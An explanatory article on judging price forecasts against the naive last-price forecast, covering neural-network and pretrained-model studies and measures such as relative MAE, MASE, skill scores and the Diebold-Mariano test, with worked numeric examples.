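The naive forecast did best on all three measures, and no regression or network configuration had a lower average RMSE. (The text at one point gives the best RNN's average as 54.62 instead of 53.97, but both are above the naive forecast's 53.16.) Without the naive forecast in the table, the models would look successful, because every MAPE is below 1% and every correlation is above 0.996. The worst network's RMSE was 11% higher than the naive forecast's, but its MAPE was only about 0.1 percentage points higher.

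The models were probably worse because they adjusted the last price in ways that had little to do with the next day's change. On a random walk, an adjustment of size $d$ adds $d^2$ to the expected squared error. The gap between 53.16 and 53.97 is what we would expect from useless adjustments with a typical size of

$$\sqrt{53.97^2 - 53.16^2} \approx 9.3 \text{ index points}$$

Averaging the forecasts of several networks cancels out some of these adjustments. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten networks, the RMSE fell to 53.71 for the best RNN and 53.90 for the best LSTM, still slightly above the naive forecast's. They used the Diebold–Mariano test to estimate how likely chance is to produce such a difference between two equally accurate forecasts. The p-values were 0.250 for the RNNs and 0.178 for the LSTMs, so neither difference was statistically significant.

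That doesn't prove the forecasts were equally accurate. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the averaged RNNs' RMSE from about 0.7% below the naive forecast's to about 2.8% above it. The networks may therefore have a very small advantage that 966 days are too few to detect, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these results.

### How an RMSE of 55 can become 34

Other researchers have reported much better results for similar models. Sitaula and Opitz argue that researchers commonly smooth the test prices, leave out the naive forecast and report only the best of many runs. Together, they argue, these practices can reduce the reported RMSE from about 55 index points to about 34, which would be 36% below the naive forecast's.

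Researchers often smooth prices with wavelet denoising, which removes small, rapid movements. Training a model on smoothed prices is legitimate as long as the test uses actual prices. If researchers smooth the test prices too, the RMSE measures how far the forecasts are from prices at which nobody could have traded. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing the test prices can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 index points.

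The ten-day example shows the effect. Suppose we replace each test price with the average of that day's price and those of the days before and after. (For the last day, we average the last two prices.)

| Forecast | RMSE against actual prices | RMSE against smoothed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average of last two | 1.15 | 0.92 |

The forecasts are the same in both columns. The two-day average is 15% worse than the naive forecast, but comparing its 0.92 with the naive forecast's 1.00 would make it look 8% better.

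Smoothing the inputs as well can reduce the error further, because a smoothed price may contain information from later days. In the example, yesterday's smoothed price already includes today's actual price. Using that smoothed price as today's forecast would give an RMSE of only 0.58 against the smoothed prices, but no forecaster could have known it in time. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing a whole series before dividing it into training and test data can leak information about the future.

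When a paper leaves out the naive forecast, readers can't tell whether its models beat yesterday's price. An LSTM with an RMSE of 54.06 looks like progress beside a regression with 54.63, even if neither does better than the naive forecast.

If a paper reports its best run, the result depends partly on luck. If the RMSEs of 30 runs are normally distributed, the lowest will typically be about two standard deviations below the average. The best LSTM configuration averaged 54.06, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so we would expect its luckiest run to reach about 52.9, just below the naive forecast's RMSE. Among the 180 runs of one-layer RNNs, the lowest RMSE was 52.99, although every configuration averaged more than 56. Researchers can legitimately choose a run by its error on separate validation data, but not by its error on the test data.

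Sitaula and Opitz don't report the runs behind the figure of 34, and they didn't repeat the earlier studies they criticize. Their estimate is plausible given the size of the individual effects, but we can't tell from it how much these practices contributed to any particular published result.

### Why forecast charts are misleading

Papers on price forecasting often include a chart in which the forecast follows the actual price closely. Sitaula and Opitz include several such charts for models that were less accurate than the naive forecast.

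The fit looks close because readers notice the sideways gap between the lines instead of the vertical one. A chart 20 centimeters wide and 10 centimeters high might cover 966 days and 1,500 index points. On that chart, a forecast that copies yesterday's price is shifted sideways by only 0.2 millimeters, while an error of 53 points is a vertical gap of 3.5 millimeters.

Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot instead, with the actual price on one axis and the forecast on the other. Perfect forecasts lie on the diagonal, and because the plot has no time axis, a forecast can't look good merely by being one day late. But over a long period the points will still cluster around the diagonal, because prices vary by much more than the typical error. Plotting the predicted changes against the actual changes avoids this. The naive forecast then appears as a straight line at a predicted change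 of zero.

Charts can also make a good forecast look bad. A naive forecast of a whole year at once is a flat line. If prices follow a random walk, that line is the best possible forecast, but Hewamalage and colleagues note that practitioners may take it for a fault in the model because real prices never stay constant.

### Cryptocurrencies, metals and used electronics

Cryptocurrencies move much more than the S&P 500, so a model has more room to improve on the naive forecast. Puoti, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Quantifying Cryptocurrency Unpredictability*, tested 12 forecasting methods on the daily dollar prices of Bitcoin, Ethereum, Litecoin, Binance Coin and XRP. The test period was the second half of 2023. These are some of the MAPEs, averaged over the five currencies and three lengths of training data:

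| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.636% | 4.616% | 11.216% |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.634% | 4.700% | 11.729% |
| ARIMA | 1.636% | 4.611% | 11.273% |
| Random forest | 1.986% | 6.534% | 16.778% |
| N-BEATS (a neural network) | 2.378% | 6.557% | 16.231% |

One day ahead, the best method beat the naive forecast by 0.002 percentage points. The random forest's MAPE of 1.986% would look excellent on its own, but its errors were 21% larger than the naive forecast's. For Bitcoin, the ARIMA model had the same MAPE as the naive forecast to three decimal places at every horizon, so the model selected by the software probably just repeated the last price.

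The study is a weaker test of RNNs and LSTMs. Their MAPEs for Bitcoin were close to the 100% that a forecast of zero dollars would get. Puoti and colleagues didn't preprocess the data, and neural networks usually need prices rescaled to small numbers. For XRP, which cost less than a dollar, the same networks had one-day MAPEs of 2.1% to 2.4%. The Bitcoin errors were therefore probably due more to the missing rescaling than to the difficulty of forecasting Bitcoin.

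A neural network can also learn to copy the last price. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) reports a MAPE of 0.72% and an RMSE of 45.7619 for the naive forecast one step ahead. A network called PatchTST matched both figures exactly. The most accurate of the listed networks had an RMSE of 45.7566, about 0.01% lower.

*Gold Price Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory and Multi-Layer Perceptron* (2025) describes an RMSE of 0.28 dollars for daily closing prices as high accuracy. This is suspiciously low. At a gold price of 2,000 dollars and a daily volatility of 1%, the naive forecast's RMSE is about 20 dollars, or 70 times as high. The model's RMSE for monthly closing prices was 26.07 dollars, 93 times its daily RMSE, whereas errors on a random walk grow only about 4.6-fold between one day and a month of 21 trading days.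 The daily model may have had access to information from the day it was predicting, but the error figures alone don't prove this.

Comparing many models with one another doesn't show whether any of them beat yesterday's price. *Forecasting Aluminum Futures Prices* (Vancsura, Tatay and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on daily prices from 2022 and 2025. Recurrent networks usually had the lowest errors, but ARIMA was highly competitive, and the differences among the best models were often too small to be statistically meaningful. If ARIMA nearly repeated the last price, as it did for Bitcoin, the recurrent networks may have improved very little on that price.

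### Large pretrained forecasting models

Newer models such as Chronos and Google's TimesFM learn from large collections of time series in many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. Patterns from other fields might help with forecasting prices, because a single price series contains so little usable information.

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested five pretrained models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. The models forecast price changes 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead, with the data presented in four ways. The test data covered January 2025 to spring 2026. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening it, which ruled out trying many variations and reporting only the successful ones.

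None of the 160 combinations of model, data format, horizon and market beat the naive forecast. The best was 0.7% worse, and models given ordinary prices had an MAE 2% to 15% higher than the naive forecast's. Yet in an earlier validation period, Upadhyay found that the correlation between predicted and actual price levels was above 0.9996 for every model and higher still for the naive forecast.

A test can also fail to find skill because it isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Upadhyay created artificial price series in which each one-minute change had an 80% chance of going in the same direction as the last. The pretrained models' MAE on these series was usually 2% to 5% below the naive forecast's at five minutes ahead, so they could use a strong pattern. When that chance was below about 60%, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test. Upadhyay's results therefore rule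 out a strong advantage on the real data but not a slight one.

Upadhyay cites a 2026 study by Konat and Sarwas in which four pretrained models also failed to beat the random walk forecast on 19 currency and bond instruments.

Forecasts for individual shares did slightly better. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* compares pretrained models with networks trained separately on the shares of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta, over horizons of up to 20 trading days. Pretrained models had the lowest errors in 8 of 10 tests, but they improved on the zero-return forecast by only around 0.1%. The improvements were statistically significant only for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google, and a few significant results can arise by chance when researchers run many such tests.

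### Forecasts that did beat the last price

Some models do beat the naive forecast by more than that. *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Baquero, 2026) discusses 23 papers and finds that the result depends on the forecast horizon. In a 2023 study by Gradojevic and colleagues, a random forest that used indicators based on past trading significantly outperformed the random walk forecast for daily Bitcoin prices, but no model did so for hourly prices.

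Baquero found no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably beat the naive forecast at horizons of one to six months under different market conditions. One reason is that few researchers have tested for this. The main evidence for these horizons comes from one preprint that Baquero co-wrote, and many papers on Bitcoin don't include a naive forecast.

A long-term trend may help with forecasts further ahead. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) reports forecasts made from 11 yearly starting points between 2014 and 2024. The naive forecast had the lowest average RMSE one and three months ahead. Its RMSE for the logarithm of the price was 0.087 at one month, equivalent to an error of a factor of about 1.2, and 0.172 at three months, a factor of about 1.5. A power law, a curve in which the price grows in proportion to a fixed power of time, began to beat the naive forecast at about six months and was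 clearly better at 12 to 24 months.

The naive forecast includes no growth, so it does badly over long horizons when a price rises as much as Bitcoin's did. Beating it shows that a trend was useful, but not that a power law was the right trend. Two-year forecasts made one year apart also overlap, so the 11 starting points provide fewer than 11 independent tests.

There is also evidence that economic data can help predict metal prices. Papenfuß and colleagues chose separate predictors for each metal and forecast its price one month ahead, using data from 1995 to 2019. They report that their regressions significantly outperformed the random walk. A month gives changes in supply and demand more time to affect the price than a day does. But a result like this is convincing only if the researchers chose the predictors without using data from the months they were forecasting.

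### Why the lowest MAPE need not earn the most

Beating the naive forecast may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be useful to a trader. *Beyond Forecast Accuracy* (Vancsura, Tatay and Bareith, 2026) compared statistical and machine-learning forecasts of copper prices by their MAPE and by the results of trading on them. In several cases, models with larger errors earned more than those with the lowest MAPE because they were better at predicting the direction of the price.

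If copper rises from 100 to 101 dollars, a forecast of 99.50 is off by 1.50 dollars and a forecast of 103 is off by 2 dollars. The forecast of 99.50 has the lower percentage error, but a trader who followed it would have bet on a fall and lost a dollar. Yi Wei's main objection to judging share price forecasts by their errors, in *Absolute Value Constraint* (2021), is that a small error doesn't show whether the forecast got the direction of the price change right.

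The size of the predicted changes matters too. Imagine a price near 100 dollars that rises or falls by 1 dollar every day, and two models that always agree on the direction and are right 55% of the time. One always predicts a change of 10 cents and the other a change of 5 dollars:

| Model | MAE (dollars) | Approximate MAPE | Average daily profit from trading one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.00% | None (no trades) |
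| Predicts 10-cent changes | 0.99 | 0.99% | 10 cents |
| Predicts 5-dollar changes | 4.90 | 4.90% | 10 cents |

A trader who follows only the predicted direction makes the same trades with either model, and so earns the same before fees. Predicting changes that are far too large raises the MAPE nearly fivefold but doesn't affect this trader's profit. The size of the predicted change would matter to a trader who bets more when it is larger, or to a company that uses the predicted price in its budget.

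MAPE also doesn't show whether a correct direction is worth trading on. In the 10-cent example, fees of more than 10 cents per trade would turn the profit into a loss, but the MAPE would stay at 0.99%. Baquero describes a study by Arain and Snudden in which most of the variables that improved Bitcoin forecasts did not produce trading profits. Only 2 of the 12 variables they examined led to significant excess profits, and only when the price was swinging widely.

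Trading results need a benchmark as well. Upadhyay tested Kronos, a model pretrained on financial data, on daily Nasdaq futures. Its forecasts had a weak but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.116 with the next session's changes. Trading on the predicted direction earned 4,682 dollars over 349 sessions, but betting on a rise every day would have earned 13,587 dollars. In a later test of 119 sessions, the correlation disappeared. Vancsura and colleagues found that the ranking of their copper models changed considerably after structural breaks, which are lasting shifts in how a market behaves. The model that earned the most in one period may therefore be a poor choice for the next.

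## Comparing a forecast with a simple one: relative error, Theil's U and MASE

An MAE of 1.05 dollars is hard to judge until we know that the naive forecast had an MAE of 1.00 dollar on the same days. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the relative MAE:

$$\text{relative MAE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the forecast}}{\text{MAE of the benchmark}}$$

A value below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the benchmark. In the ten-day example, with the naive forecast as the benchmark, the relative MAE is 1.05 for the two-day average and 1.10 for the constant forecast of 100 dollars.

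Theil's U2 is the same ratio calculated with RMSE. It is 1.15 for the two-day average and 1.30 for the constant forecast. Armstrong and Collopy note that forecasters outside economics rarely use it, and that only 2% of the 145 experts in one survey preferred it. Armstrong and Collopy proposed a ratio of absolute errors because it is easier to explain. If the actual value is 115, a model that forecasts 120 has an error of 5 and a naive forecast of 105 has an error of 10, so the ratio is 0.5.

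Skill expresses the same comparison as an improvement:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the benchmark}}$$

A forecast that halves the benchmark's error has a skill of 50%. The two-day average has a skill of −5% with MAE, −15% with RMSE and −33% with the mean squared error. A skill figure is therefore only clear if we know which error measure it is based on.

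Skill scores are especially common in weather forecasting. The UK Met Office and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts use them as headline figures, according to *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019). The paper describes skill as the share of the possible improvement that a forecast achieves, so a perfect forecast scores 100%. One objection is that no forecast can reach 100% if part of the outcome is unpredictable. On a random walk, the highest expected skill over the naive forecast is zero.

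Skill is also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors and the same expected squared error. The true skill of one over the other is zero, but the average skill measured over $N$ forecasts is

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-2}$$

This is −25% for ten forecasts and −0.2% for 1,000. The bias arises because the ratio can become very large when the benchmark happens to do well, but can't fall below zero when the benchmark does badly.

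### Changing the unit or the level

Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the errors of the forecast and the benchmark by 100, which cancels in the ratio. Adding cash or debt to the share doesn't change either forecast's errors. The table shows this for the two-day average:

| Version of the example | MAPE | RMSE | Relative MAE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, in dollars | 1.05% | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
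| Share, in cents | 1.05% | 115 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Share plus 900 dollars in cash | 0.10% | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Share minus 90 dollars of debt | 10.58% | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

Only the two ratios stay the same throughout.

For a price in a narrow range, we can also estimate the relative MAE from published MAPEs, as long as the paper includes the naive forecast. We divide the model's MAPE by the naive forecast's, which works because both are calculated using the same actual prices. In the S&P 500 study, the ratio for the best RNN is about 1.02.

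### MASE and RMSSE

A relative MAE requires enough forecasts in the test period to calculate a meaningful benchmark error. If there is only one forecast and the price happens not to change, the naive error is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* avoids this by taking the naive error from the earlier data used to fit the model. If those data are $y_1$ to $y_n$, then

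$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the forecast in the test period}}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The divisor in MASE is zero only if every value in the fitting data is the same. MASE therefore also works for series that contain zeros or negative values, such as the Walt Disney returns for which MAPE fails. Hyndman and Koehler called MASE the best available measure and proposed making it the standard.

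The ten-day example happens to be one of the rare cases in which MASE doesn't work, because the share closed at 100 dollars on both days of its history. Suppose instead that there is a longer history, in which the naive forecast had an MAE of 50 cents. The price moved by a dollar a day in the test period, so even the naive forecast then has a MASE of 2. The table also shows what happens if the fitting period was as volatile as the test period or twice as volatile:

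| Naive MAE in the fitting period | MASE of naive | MASE of two-day average | MASE of constant 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 dollars | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 1.00 dollar | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 2.00 dollars | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The forecasts and the test prices are the same in every row, and MASE always ranks the forecasts correctly. But a MASE of 0.53 for the two-day average means only that the test period was calmer than the fitting period, not that the average beat the naive forecast.

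Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a guide to a forecasting software package, states that a MASE of 0.8 means a model is 20% better than the seasonal naive forecast, but this is true only if the naive forecast is as accurate in the test period as in the fitting period.

The horizon causes a similar problem, because the standard divisor is a one-step error and the test may include forecasts many steps ahead. On a random walk with normally distributed changes, naive forecasts for each of the next ten days, all made on the same day, have an expected MASE of about 2.2, even if volatility stays the same. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* therefore explains a MASE of 2 as an error twice the naive forecast's one-step error in the fitting data, rather than in the test period.

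In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which tests large pretrained forecasting models, the naive forecast's MASE ranges from about 1.2 to 4.4. A model with a MASE of 2 could therefore be much better or much worse than the naive forecast. Reporting both values makes the comparison clear. For a single series, dividing the model's MASE by the naive forecast's cancels the error from the fitting period and leaves the relative MAE.

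The squared version of MASE is the root mean squared scaled error:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE of the forecast in the test period}}{\text{MSE of the naive forecast in the fitting period}}}$$

According to *error-measures function*, a page of software documentation, the M5 forecasting competition, which was about retail sales, used RMSSE. If a product sells in only 30% of weeks, its median sales are zero, so MASE favours a forecast of zero every week. RMSSE favours forecasting the mean, which is more useful to a shop deciding how much to order. RMSSE has the same weakness as MASE when volatility changes between the fitting and test periods.

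### Averaging ratios over many series

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, point out a problem with averaging MASE over several series. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's MAE on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the method look 25% worse than the naive forecast. If we use the method as the benchmark instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the naive forecast looks 25% worse.

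The geometric mean avoids this contradiction by multiplying the ratios and taking a root. For 0.5 and 2 it is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$$

so neither forecast comes out ahead. Davydenko and Fildes recommend calculating the relative MAE for each series and then taking the geometric mean, with more weight for series that have more forecasts.

They applied this to 412 products of a European manufacturer of household and personal care goods. The company's software produced a statistical forecast for each month, and its experts changed 69% of these forecasts. The results for the changed forecasts depend heavily on the measure:

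| Experts' changes | MAPE before | MAPE after | Average relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 38.9% | 61.5% | 0.96 |
| Downward | 70.5% | 45.1% | 0.71 |
| All | 47.9% | 56.9% | 0.90 |

The relative MAE compared the experts' forecasts with the statistical forecast. By that measure, the experts reduced errors by 10% on average, but judged by MAPE, they seemed to make the forecasts worse. Months with very low sales inflated the MAPE. A manager who looked only at MAPE might have told the experts to stop adjusting the forecasts.

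If a method makes no errors on one series, its ratio for that series is zero, which makes the geometric mean over all series zero, however badly the method does on the others. If the benchmark makes no errors, the ratio is infinite. To limit these extremes, Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 10 with 10. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use limits of 0.01 and 100 in *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks.

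These extremes are much more common when researchers calculate a ratio for each forecast instead of one for each series. If we used the constant forecast as the benchmark in the ten-day example, its errors on days 6 and 10 would be zero. The two-day average is off by 1.50 dollars on both days, so the ratios for those days would be infinite, while the ratio of the two MAEs is a reasonable 0.95.

The geometric mean of single-forecast ratios can also favor a method that is often very close but occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes compare two sets of simulated errors that have the same RMSE, but one set has more very small and very large errors. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.69, which favors that set.

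### Choosing the benchmark

A forecaster can make almost any method look good by choosing a weak benchmark. Electricity demand follows daily and weekly patterns, so demand in the same hour a week ago may be a much better guide than demand in the last hour of the night. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the seasonal naive forecast when the data have a clear seasonal pattern.

The tasks in fev-bench show how much the choice matters. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the ordinary naive forecast had a skill of −16.7% compared with the seasonal naive forecast. We can use this figure to convert the skill of other methods, because geometric means of ratios can be divided by one another (unless many ratios reach the limits):

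| Method | Skill over seasonal naive | Skill over naive |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained model) | 35.5% | 45% |
| Combination of statistical methods | 16.4% | 28% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 14% |
| Naive | −16.7% | 0% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but they all look better in the second, so a company could advertise 45% rather than 35.5% without changing its model.

For share prices, the seasonal naive forecast is too easy to beat. On a random walk, the price from five trading days earlier is off by about 2.2 times as much as the last price. A model could halve the seasonal naive forecast's error and still be 12% worse than a forecast that repeats the last price.

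The mean of past values is a good benchmark for a series that varies randomly around a stable level, such as the rolls of a die. Weather forecasters often use a version of it called climatology. The mean is a poor benchmark for a price that drifts away from its old average.

Some commodities and currencies also have a forward price, which buyers and sellers agree on today for delivery at a later date. Suppose natural gas costs 30 dollars in summer and the forward price for January is 40. A model forecasts 39, and the actual January price is 41. The model is off by 2 dollars and the naive forecast of 30 is off by 11, so the ratio is 0.18. But the forward price is off by only 1 dollar, and measured against it the model's ratio is 2. Traders already expected most of the winter rise that the model predicted. A forward price can include compensation for risk as well as a forecast, but anyone who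 can look it up should expect a model to improve on it.

Sometimes the most relevant benchmark is the method a company already uses. Armstrong advises testing a method against reasonable alternatives, and simple ones can be among the most accurate. In Schnaars's 1984 study of 98 annual series of consumer product sales, the naive forecast was as accurate as any of the other five methods tested. Researchers should choose the benchmark before they see the test results, so that they can't pick the one that did worst.

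### Could the difference be due to chance?

A relative MAE of 0.98 may reflect a real advantage or a lucky test period. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced in 1995, is the usual way to tell them apart. We first calculate how much larger one forecast's error is than the other's on each day, using absolute or squared errors. We then divide the average of these differences, $\bar d$, by its standard error:

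$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

If the two forecasts are equally accurate and the test is long enough, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values above 1.96 or below −1.96 occur about 5% of the time.

In the ten-day example, the absolute error of the two-day average is 50 cents larger than the naive forecast's on five days, 50 cents smaller on four and equal on one. The average difference is 5 cents and its standard error is about 16 cents, so the test statistic is 0.32. Two equally accurate forecasts would differ by at least this much about three times out of four, although ten days are too few for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. If the average difference and its variability stayed the same, the difference would become statistically significant after about 380 days.

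Forecasts for several days ahead need a standard error that accounts for their overlap. A five-day forecast made on Monday and another made on Tuesday share four days of price changes, so their errors tend to be similar. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, simulated 10,000 comparisons with 1,000 forecasts each to examine which error measures suit the test. The test statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not for percentage errors or for errors divided by the random walk's error on the same day. Dividing by values close to zero produces results so extreme that the average no longer behaves as the test assumes. Scaled errors avoid this because MASE divides every error in a series by the same number, which cancels in the test statistic.

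The objection to percentage errors matters less for share prices. Franses's simulated values were centered on zero, but a price that stays between 98 and 102 dollars is never close to zero, so the test would give almost the same result for percentage errors as for absolute errors.

When models are compared over many series, the result may depend on which series were included. To check this, Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples, with replacement, from their 100 tasks and recalculated the results for each sample. Chronos-2 was reliably more accurate than the other models. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were so close that either could have come second with a different selection of tasks.

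### How far below 1 can the ratio go?

Suppose weekly sales vary around a stable level, and each week's deviation is pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best possible forecast is the level itself, and its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$. The naive forecast includes last week's noise and also misses this week's, so its mean squared error is $2\sigma^2$. The lowest ratio anyone can expect is therefore

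$$\text{relative RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}} \approx 0.71$$

In *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, Steve Morlidge uses this result, derived by Paul Goodwin, to estimate how much forecast error companies could avoid. Morlidge rounds it to 0.7 and applies it to the relative MAE. This is correct if the noise is normally distributed, but the limit for the relative MAE is somewhat different for other kinds of noise. For rolls of a fair die, for example, always forecasting 3.5 gives a relative RMSE of 0.71 and a relative MAE of 0.77.

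The ratio can be lower if the naive forecast misses a pattern. If sales rise each week by twice the standard deviation of the noise, a forecaster who knows the trend can reach a relative RMSE of 0.41.

For share prices, the limit is much closer to 1. The 0.7 depends on last week's noise having no effect on this week's sales. On a random walk, each change becomes part of the price and stays there, so the last price contains no noise for a better method to remove. Many series are somewhere in between. If a share $\varphi$ of each deviation from the level carries over to the next period, the lowest expected relative RMSE one step ahead is

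$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{2}}$$

| Share of each deviation that carries over | Lowest relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure noise) | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.97 |
| 99% | 0.997 |
| 100% (random walk) | 1 |

A ratio of 0.9 would be mediocre for sales that vary around a stable level, but extraordinary for a daily share price. A ratio of 0.7 for a share price would be a reason to check whether the model had access to future data.

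### Companies that did worse than the naive forecast

Morlidge calculated the relative MAE for products from two companies:

| Company | Products | Period | Ratio below 0.7 | Ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 124 | 52 weeks | 2% | 27% |
| Consumer durables | 880 | 28 months | 9% | 26% |

For about a quarter of the products, the company would have had smaller errors by repeating the last period's sales. Morlidge suspects that employees increased the errors by changing the statistical forecasts inappropriately.

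A larger study in 2014 found even worse results. Morlidge collected forecasts for about 17,500 products from eight businesses, all of which used statistical forecasting software. The ratio was above 1 for 52% of the forecasts, and only 5% of products had a ratio below 0.5. The ratio had no visible relationship with accuracy measured as 100 minus MAPE. The companies with the highest and lowest accuracy by that measure had similar ratios.

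Some of these results may be due to chance. With an average of only about 29 periods per product, a forecast exactly as good as the naive forecast will have a ratio above 1 about half the time. But chance can't easily explain why the forecasts for the typical product were no better than the naive forecast.

The choice of MAE may explain part of it. At least a third of the actual values in the 2014 study were zero. Consider a product that sells one unit in 30% of weeks, at random, and nothing in the others. A forecaster who knows this and always predicts the mean of 0.3 units has an MAE of 0.42, the same as the naive forecast. The relative MAE is therefore 1, although the forecaster's mean squared error is half that of the naive forecast. A company that needs to know average demand could forecast it very well and still look no better than the naive forecast in Morlidge's data.

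### What recent forecasting benchmarks report

Researchers now test pretrained forecasting models on benchmarks, which are large public collections of tasks. Three of the main ones, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, compare models with the seasonal naive forecast. *t0* (2026) explains that GIFT-Eval and TIME divide each model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of the ratios over all tasks. The two versions of the model it introduces scored 0.685 and 0.665 on TIME. Fev-bench subtracts the average ratio from 1 and reports the result as skill.

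Dividing one MASE by another largely removes the problem of calm or volatile fitting periods. The problem disappears completely when a task contains only one series, because the result is the relative MAE. These collections also score forecasts of the whole range of possible values, again relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) calculates skill against the last observed value instead of the seasonal naive forecast, so its scores aren't comparable with fev-bench's. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* relies mainly on MASE but also divides each model's MAE and RMSE by those of the seasonal naive forecast. The resulting rankings agree closely with the MASE ranking.

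Many of these collections also report a win rate, which is how often a model has a lower error than another model on the same task. Shchur and colleagues warn that the win rate ignores the size of the difference and changes whenever someone adds a new model, so they report it together with skill.

The leading models change quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model came sixth out of 29 methods on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. But high skill on such a collection doesn't mean that a model can predict share prices. In *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for series that can be forecast and used a statistical test to detect pure noise. A daily share price leaves far less room for improvement than most of the series that remain.

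### What the ratios leave out

A good ratio can hide the errors that matter most. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that has a MASE of 0.662 but completely misses the sharp spikes in the actual values. If the series were the load on a power grid, those spikes could be the main reason to forecast it.

Ratios also don't measure the size of errors in money. Armstrong and Collopy point out that reducing an error from 40 to 20 counts as much as reducing it from 10 to 5. Suppose a company buys 100 tonnes of one metal and 10,000 tonnes of another. The naive forecast is off on average by 50 dollars a tonne for the first and 8 dollars for the second. A model with a relative MAE of 0.9 for both metals reduces the average error in the company's budget by 500 dollars for the first and 8,000 dollars for the second.

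The direction of an error can matter more than its size. For example, a shop might order exactly as many units as it expects to sell, losing 5 dollars for every unit it runs short and 1 dollar for every unit left over. Suppose the naive forecast is off by 10 units on average. A model that is always 8 units too low has a relative MAE of 0.8 and costs the shop 40 dollars each time. A model that is always 12 units too high has a relative MAE of 1.2 but costs the shop only 12 dollars each time.
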